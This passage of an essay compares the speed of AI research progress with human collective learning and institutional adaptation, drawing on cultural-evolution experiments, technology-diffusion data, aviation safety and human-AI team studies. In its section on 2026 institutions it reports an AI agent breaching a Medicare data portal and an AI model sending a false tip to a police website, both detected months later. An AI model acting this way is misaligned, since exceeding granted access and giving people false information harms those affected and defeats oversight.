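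If METR is right, however, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms. Suppose the computing used to train models grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of algorithms sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Two years' progress in one year would mean growth of 24 × 24, or 576-fold. If computing still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 144-fold that year, which would normally take almost three years.

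Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, the work must go four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

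These numbers are rough, but the reasoning also shows that AI development, like human culture, has parts that faster thinking alone does not speed up. Even if researchers work ten times as fast, progress only doubles as long as they have to wait for experiments and new chips.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, is a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is a company's account of its own work, so it carries less weight than an outside assessment like METR's.

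### Two speeds from one test

Estimates of the speed of AI progress also depend heavily on what researchers measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt set the standard for comparison.

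Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing needed to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores have not sped up in the same way and double every 14.6 months.

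The first measure implies a sixteenfold improvement in a year, and the second implies less than a twofold improvement. Both can be correct, because if each additional experiment adds less than the one before, a model that needs far fewer experiments may still end with only a slightly better result. Experts who work without AI would fall behind even at the slower rate, a doubling every 14.6 months, because no training course improves a human expert's performance that fast.

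Models do much worse when they have to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could match a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a training technique in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The agents were still far from replacing the people who invent new techniques.

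Test results may also exaggerate how quickly AI is becoming useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. It measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and looks at the length AI can complete 80% of the time. The task lengths estimated from test scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people have more time to adapt than the test results suggest, although AI is still taking on longer tasks.

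## Experiments on how groups of people accumulate skill

TasteVal compared AI with the best single expert on each problem, whereas Prescott would compare it with the whole human population. Researchers on cultural evolution call such a population a collective brain. They treat it as one problem-solving system whose output depends on how many people it has, how well connected they are and how faithfully they pass on what they know. If these researchers are right, an AI could be cleverer than any one person and still be far less capable than people are collectively. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested parts of this idea on toddlers, players of computer games and people trying to speed up a wheel.

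### Toddlers and apes

An adult who outperforms a chimpanzee has had years of help from other people. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) therefore tested children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. They gave 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans the same 16 tasks, which took each participant three to five hours. Some tasks involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze.

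| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Despite humans' much larger brains, the children were no better than chimpanzees overall at dealing with objects, but they were much better at learning from people. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, the capacity for culture is a product of slow biological evolution, but people already have it by the age of two.

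The social result depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on several physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

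The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in reasoning about objects. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that macaques and baboons scored much like apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. The children's lead over chimpanzees in copying is therefore a firmer finding than their tie in reasoning about objects, which is weak evidence of equal ability if the tests cannot distinguish baboons from chimpanzees.

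### More people to keep a skill and to learn from

Henrich's model predicts that large groups keep difficult skills that small groups lose. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested this on 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. In each of 15 rounds of a computer game, a player could draw an easy arrowhead for a small reward or a fishing net, which earned more but was easy to get wrong. All the players saw demonstrations of both at the start, and after that they could learn only from their own attempts and from others in their group.

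In the last round, nobody was making nets in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen. Larger groups also made more improvements to both tools.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A group of sixteen has sixteen chances of including a net-maker, so it should keep the net more often than a pair even if its members are no more skilled. They argued that the large groups had kept it less often than this would predict.

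*Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimates that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending up with arrowheads. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would do so 64% of the time (0.8²), and all members of a group of sixteen about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). The observed shares were 53% and 8%, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

This answers the objection and also shows how the large groups succeeded. Their members made nets slightly more often than members of small groups, but that difference could be due to chance too. The large groups kept the skill mainly because a group keeps a skill as long as one member has it. Derex accepts this and notes that theorists expect group size to help mainly in this way.

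Learning from several people can also improve the skill itself. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014), people learned to use an image-editing tool over ten laboratory "generations", each of which learned from the one before. Skill rose steadily across generations when participants could observe five members of the previous generation, but did not improve when they could observe only one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Later generations lost some of the skill in both conditions, but lost it faster when each learner had only one person to watch. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five people to learn from was more skilled than those with one.

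Seeing more examples does not always help people improve. In the experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person learned from a single predecessor, and even then they improved no more than the planes of people who practised alone. The larger groups contained better planes, but their members apparently had too much to remember and did not copy the best ones selectively. Hawking's reader in a national library has the same problem of too much material, on a larger scale.

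How people pass on a skill also matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, covers chains of people who made paper planes, hand-axes and baskets. Their work was more likely to improve over the generations when they could teach or talk to each other.

### Why less contact can produce more

Having more people to learn from usually helps, but Derex and Robert Boyd found a case in 2016 where letting everyone see everything was not the best arrangement. They asked students to treat an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time from a list of six, which allows 56 combinations. Two of these combinations each produced a new ingredient that led to a line of further discoveries. The best remedies required discoveries from both lines.

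An experiment placed 144 students in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* In the fully connected groups, all six members could see each other's results throughout. *Collective minds* describes the partly connected groups as working in three pairs that exchanged members twice. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% of those in the partly connected groups found the most complex remedies, while nobody in the fully connected groups did.

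In a fully connected group, someone makes a good start on one line, the other five see the high score and copy it, and all six then work on improving the same remedy. Separate pairs may start on different lines. When they exchange members, the newcomer brings a discovery the pair hasn't seen, which they can combine with their own.

Some contact is still essential, because pairs that never exchanged members could not have combined their discoveries. Derex and Boyd also designed the problem so that solving it required two lines of work. If one line had been enough, keeping the pairs apart would only have delayed the spread of the best idea. But many real problems probably have several promising starting points. If every hospital adopts the first treatment that works, nobody may be left to develop a better one.

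*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with simulated learners. Large, partly connected groups also did better in this experiment, and groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. The reasoning of individual members still played an important part.

### A faster wheel that nobody understands better

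Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested Boyd's claim that copying can improve a tool nobody understands. Participants could slide four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a sloping rail. The French research agency CNRS explains that the wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, and accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher up.

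The participants formed chains of five. Each made five attempts and passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person. They also took a test in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Derex and colleagues report that five pairs differed in how the weight was spread around the axle and five in the position of the centre of mass.

The wheels became faster along the chain, but the people at the end understood them no better than those at the beginning. In other chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. Most of these theories described only one of the two factors. Receiving such a theory discouraged people from trying other settings and so distorted what they learned about the wheel.

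This is the clearest case of a group's performance exceeding its members' understanding, but the task made it easy to improve without understanding. Each attempt produced an exact speed within seconds, and a bad setting did no harm. A country that changes how it teaches reading may wait years for the results and then have trouble separating them from the effects of other changes. Understanding is more useful when people can make only a few attempts. Understanding may help even with the wheel, since *Negative observational learning might play a limited role* cites another study with the same set-up in which better understanding led to more improvement.

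*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that participants who had studied physics at school and worked at a screen reveal little about how prehistoric people learned to hunt with poisoned arrows. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the results to human origins. The greater difficulty for the argument about AI is that trying settings and keeping the best ones does not require people, and a computer could simulate thousands of wheels in the time it takes someone to move four weights.

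### The dispute over real populations

Real societies provide evidence over much longer periods, but researchers cannot control who learns from whom. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports the same relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

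Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the evidence as a whole did not support the claim that population size drives cultural complexity. They counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two found that population size mattered. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food supply would fail. Even the two positive results might reflect specialisation. A larger society can support a full-time blacksmith, who becomes more skilled through practice, not because more people are trying to copy the best smith.

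They also disputed the Tasmanian case from which Henrich's model began. Bone points are the only objects that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make than bone points. If their population had become too small to sustain difficult skills, they should have lost these harder skills first.

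Nine researchers, including Henrich, Boyd, Kline and Derex, replied later that year. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, left Tasmania for a separate paper and concentrated on the model and the eight studies. The three main disagreements were:

- **Whom people copy.** Vaesen and colleagues pointed out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, whereas everyone in Henrich's model copies the most skilled person. According to the reply, people learn from their parents first and turn to experts later. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.
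- **What happens when skill declines.** Vaesen and colleagues imagined fishers whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90, and who might simply keep using their nets. Henrich and colleagues answered that the parts of a tool depend on each other. People who forget how to make bowstrings do not have slightly worse bows, because a bow without a string is useless.
- **Which population counts.** The model concerns the number of people who share knowledge, but the negative studies used census figures for small communities. Many of these communities traded with their neighbours, and three in northern California even shared a currency of shells.

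Henrich's equations settle part of the first disagreement. Suppose people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. Skill then changes *p* times as much in each generation as it would if they always copied the best person. If *p* is a tenth, skills grow or decay a tenth as fast, but maintaining them takes just as many people. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies anyone better than their parents.

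The third reply is reasonable but makes the model harder to test. If census figures do not measure how many people share knowledge, a positive result based on them is also less convincing, unless the groups were isolated. Henrich and colleagues offer other evidence, including findings that larger Polynesian populations gained new words faster and lost old ones more slowly, and that larger cities produced more patents. They also say that the model has "withstood multiple experimental tests by independent researchers", but several of those experimenters co-wrote the reply.

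One of their examples comes closer to a direct test. Women in Tonga were learning a weaving technique that had disappeared after contact with Europeans and that weavers had begun to reconstruct from a tattered museum specimen. A researcher measured how well the learners did and used the results to estimate the quantities in Henrich's model. The estimates indicated that the women could plausibly lose the skill again if their teachers were not good enough.

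*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes the evidence as mixed and mentions a suggestion that population size matters more among farmers than among hunter-gatherers. The dispute is about whether a few hundred or a few thousand people can sustain a toolkit, so it has little bearing on a world of billions.

### Are some groups more intelligent in general?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have one too. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. A single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in performance between groups.

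This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, shared speaking turns more evenly, and included more women. This would strongly support the idea that human ability belongs to groups more than to individual brains.

Others could not reproduce important parts of the result. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no such factor in 2016 among groups that worked together online by text. A year later, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three studies with 312 people in which the intelligence of individual members explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the predicted effect.

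In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, and how well people worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. They had much more data than Bates and Gupta, but one of the people who proposed the factor took part in the analysis. It is reasonable to accept that some groups do better than others across many tasks, but it is less certain how far this depends on having clever members. The groups worked together only briefly, so the studies show how a team performs, not how knowledge builds up over generations.

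### Groups without a rival

None of these experiments set a group against a competitor that learned faster. The fishing net worked as well in the fifteenth round as in the first, and the virus did not change while the students looked for a cure. Against a faster rival, some of what helped these groups could hurt them. The partly connected groups found better remedies because their members did not all adopt the first good idea, but exploring several ideas takes time. A hospital facing a virus that changes every week might have to use the first treatment that works, even if it could find a better one by waiting.

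## The historical record of how fast institutions adapt

Factories, airlines and governments have had to adjust to changes they could not pause, and there are good records of how long it took them. The delay has three parts. Someone has to notice that something new is useful or dangerous, people with authority have to decide what to do about it, and others have to carry out the decision. These parts can differ greatly in length. An engineer may see in an afternoon that a bridge is cracking, but the council may argue over the money for a year, and the builders may need two more.

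### How long new technologies take to arrive

The adoption lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its use in a given place or organisation. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

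Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew. Use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a country where use is still climbing steeply after it has levelled off elsewhere probably started later. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method is rough, and in nearly a third of cases it put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn left those cases out.

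Newer technologies spread faster. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and this trend began long before computers. In 2026, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Some of their average lags are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
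|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

AI reaches most people through computers and phones they already own, so its lag should be closer to the internet's than to solar power's. But the figure for 4G counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology but falling further behind in how much they use it.

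These lags reflect poverty as well as slow learning, since a country may understand railways but be unable to pay for one. They can also shrink. Before its political revolution in the late 1860s, Japan was about as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but it adopted the technologies of the twentieth century about as quickly as the United States. Changing a country's institutions can therefore greatly speed up its adaptation, though in Japan this took decades.

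### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

The economic historian Paul David is the usual source for the claim that institutions need decades to absorb a new technology. His example is the electric motor, which made little difference to American productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts running through the building. Machines had to stand where the shafts reached, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in a lighter, single-storey building, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest.

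David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to cost. The old steam and water-powered plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay, and electricity became much cheaper only when regional utilities built large power stations in the 1910s. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In the same decade, the output that American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after some thirty years of growth below 1%. The end of mass immigration from Europe also contributed to this growth, because it had made labour much more expensive and so gave owners another reason to reorganise.

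Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested this account on individual factories in North Carolina. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified increased their output per worker by about 10% relative to those that did not, and mills that ran on electricity alone were more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than distant ones, and corporate-owned factories were more likely to do so than others, mainly because they had more capital. Most of the delay was therefore in carrying out the change, since an owner who understood the benefits of electricity might still have to wait for a power line nearby.

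Devine (1983) describes the switch to electric motors as perhaps the fastest and most complete change of its kind, although it took 45 years from their first use in a factory.

An office that uses AI to draft the same reports for the same committees resembles a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. But a new company has no old committees, and it doesn't need a different kind of building to use AI. If companies designed around AI from the start drive out older ones, adoption could be much faster than electrification was. Replacing companies this way would help the economy adapt but do little for people who depended on the old organisations.

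### How airlines learned from crashes

Civil aviation is one of the best examples of institutions learning from their failures. In 2024 Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
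| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade and is now about a fortieth of what it was. Better engines and instruments account for part of this, but airlines and regulators also became better at noticing danger. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which crews from any airline could report their mistakes. Every airline could then learn from a near miss at one of them, much as people in a larger collective brain have more people to learn from.

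Institutions can still be slow to decide and to carry out their decisions. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The American aviation regulator warned pilots within ten days but let the aircraft keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, about fifteen more would crash over the life of the fleet. It grounded the type only in March 2019, three days after a second one crashed in Ethiopia. Boeing and the regulator then took 20 months to correct the software, retrain pilots and return the aircraft to service in the United States.

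Aviation is also an unusually easy field to learn in. A crash is impossible to overlook, flight recorders show what led to it, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson stays useful. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone finishes investigating what it did. Airlines had hundreds of crashes to learn from, and none of them ended aviation. People could not learn this way from a mistake that made them lose control of AI altogether.

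### Whether slow adoption gives people time

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor regard much of this slowness as protection. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development, adoption by individuals and firms, and wider spread through society, which may need new laws and organisations. AI helps or harms people mainly when they use it, so each of these stages gives someone a chance to prevent harm, even if the methods improve very fast.

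Narayanan and Kapoor point out that having access to AI is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Such figures date quickly, but they show how much use can lag behind access.

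In dangerous work, organisations have good reasons to wait. A tool from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found.

The most useful example for the culture reply comes from finance. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. No committee could meet quickly enough to stop such a crash, but with a circuit breaker, people decide in advance when trading should stop and a machine applies the decision. This lets slow institutions control a fast process, provided they can foresee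 the danger and define it precisely enough for a machine to recognise.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption also helps people prepare for AI only if they use the time, and institutions do not always do so. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the large and obvious costs of failing to modernise.

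### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect institutions to have much less time to adapt. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does a large share of research, they think it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

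In one thought experiment, the history of 1925 to 2025 happens ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

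Faster technological change would not make people think or talk faster, and many institutions would keep their schedules, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, almost 17 years' worth of technological change would occur in the 20 months that the 737 MAX was grounded.

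Some of these schedules are fixed by law. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

The tenfold speed-up is a forecast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would not apply equally everywhere. Mathematics and computer science would advance fastest, while fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would advance less. Their argument would still hold with a smaller speed-up, because regulation already lags digital technology and even a doubling would widen the gap.

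Both pairs of writers think institutions are slow. This slowness affects some uses of AI more than others. A new drug has to pass trials and win approval before it reaches patients, but a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits of AI more than its harms.

### What institutions did in 2026

Events in 2026 support both sides. On 21 November, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two more years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The problem was disagreement among countries, not a failure to notice these weapons. Russia resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on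 a nonbinding agreement.

In other cases governments could not begin to respond because they did not at first know that anything had happened. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little damage, but The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

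American states moved faster than the diplomats in Geneva. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reports that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, under a law signed in July 2026.

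California's law took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick compared with electrification. But the audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, the year and a half before then would bring three years' worth of progress. The reporting deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident, so they do not help if nobody notices what an agent has done.

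### Which delays AI can shorten

Software security gives the clearest evidence that AI can help institutions respond. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws, more than in any earlier full year. Krebs on Security reported that the company credited language models for the volume. AI had made flaws much faster to find, and Microsoft was able to fix them quickly enough to keep up.

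Other software maintainers have not kept up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. In a critical review of the ledger, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed, though some of the rest may be recent reports or unrecorded repairs. Microsoft can fix flaws faster because it controls its own code, pays people to repair it and can send updates straight to its customers, while many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. For those volunteers, faster discovery mostly means a longer backlog, and an attacker with a similar AI might find the same flaws before they are fixed.

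AI could also speed up part of the work of carrying out a decision by helping maintainers write and test repairs. It has less effect on the parts that delayed electrification, such as building power lines and raising capital, or on the months airlines need to retrain pilots.

Deciding is the hardest part to speed up, because the delay often comes from disagreement. The governments in Geneva had 13 years to inform themselves, and a better summary of the arguments would not have removed Russia's objection to binding rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing AI tools for negotiation and advice, removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using them, and designing new institutions, all before the pace increases. But some delays have a purpose. Public notice of a vaccine meeting gives critics time to study the evidence, and a regulator that abolished the notice would decide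 sooner but might miss their objections.

A government could avoid most of the delay by letting AI make the decision. A circuit breaker also acts without human approval, but it applies a limit that people chose and can change. If AI also chose the limits, the institution would keep pace with AI, but people would no longer make its decisions.

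## Trials of people, AI and people working with AI

In Prescott's version of the culture reply, people keep making the decisions and use AI as a tool. A doctor who diagnoses more patients correctly with AI than without it fits this description. But if the AI alone would have been right even more often, the hospital has no medical reason to keep the doctor involved. A full test of the reply therefore needs to measure, on the same task, how well people do alone, how well AI does alone, and how well they do together, but few experiments include all three.

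### A claim and two predictions

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". They accept that computers beat people at chess because people are slow, but think speed is irrelevant to most work. In the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

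They also think that in many fields trained people already do about as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors are due to chance. No forecaster can call every close election correctly, however intelligent. In 2025 this led them to two predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
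- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that their claim about intelligence is "approximately true by construction", because if people and their AI count as one unit, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. It also gives an example in which people were far from the limit for reasons other than speed. Human predictions of protein structures had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

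The objection would be correct if people always knew when to defer to AI, because then they would never do worse than the AI alone. But people sometimes overrule AI when it is right, so the claim can be tested and may be false.

### What happened in chess

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. He beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997.

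Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. From 1998 until at least 2017, he argued that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* estimates that the human partner became useless around 2013, but gives no data for this date.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen to a player who gets no worse. Suppose an AI gives the right answer a share *a* of the time. Its human partner corrects a share *h* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The team does better than the AI alone only if

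(1 − *a*)*h* > *as*.

A person who corrects a quarter of an AI's mistakes can still make the results worse by changing right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person helps as long as they spoil fewer than one in 16 of its right answers, but if it is right 99% of the time, they must spoil fewer than one in about 400. A more accurate AI's mistakes are also likely to be harder to spot.

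### Teams compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks in which people outperformed the AI.

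The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and reads new experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and reaches much the same conclusion. The differences below are in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
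| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The 2026 figure of −0.35 is less certain because only 171 of the results included a measurement of AI alone. It is also not a direct comparison between teams and AI working alone, because the better partner was sometimes the person. Individual results vary widely, and the analysis leaves out recent work still awaiting peer review.

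AI helped people most on tasks where it was better than they were. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the AI might do even better alone on those tasks. People and AI together did better when they took different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that something else about those experiments may explain this.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) compares seven studies of medical tasks such as reading X-rays and heart traces. In three of them, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than unaided people and corrected some of their mistakes, but people did not correct the AI's mistakes well enough for the two together to beat the AI alone.

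People can also help because they make different mistakes from AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined the diagnoses of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because many of their errors cancelled out.

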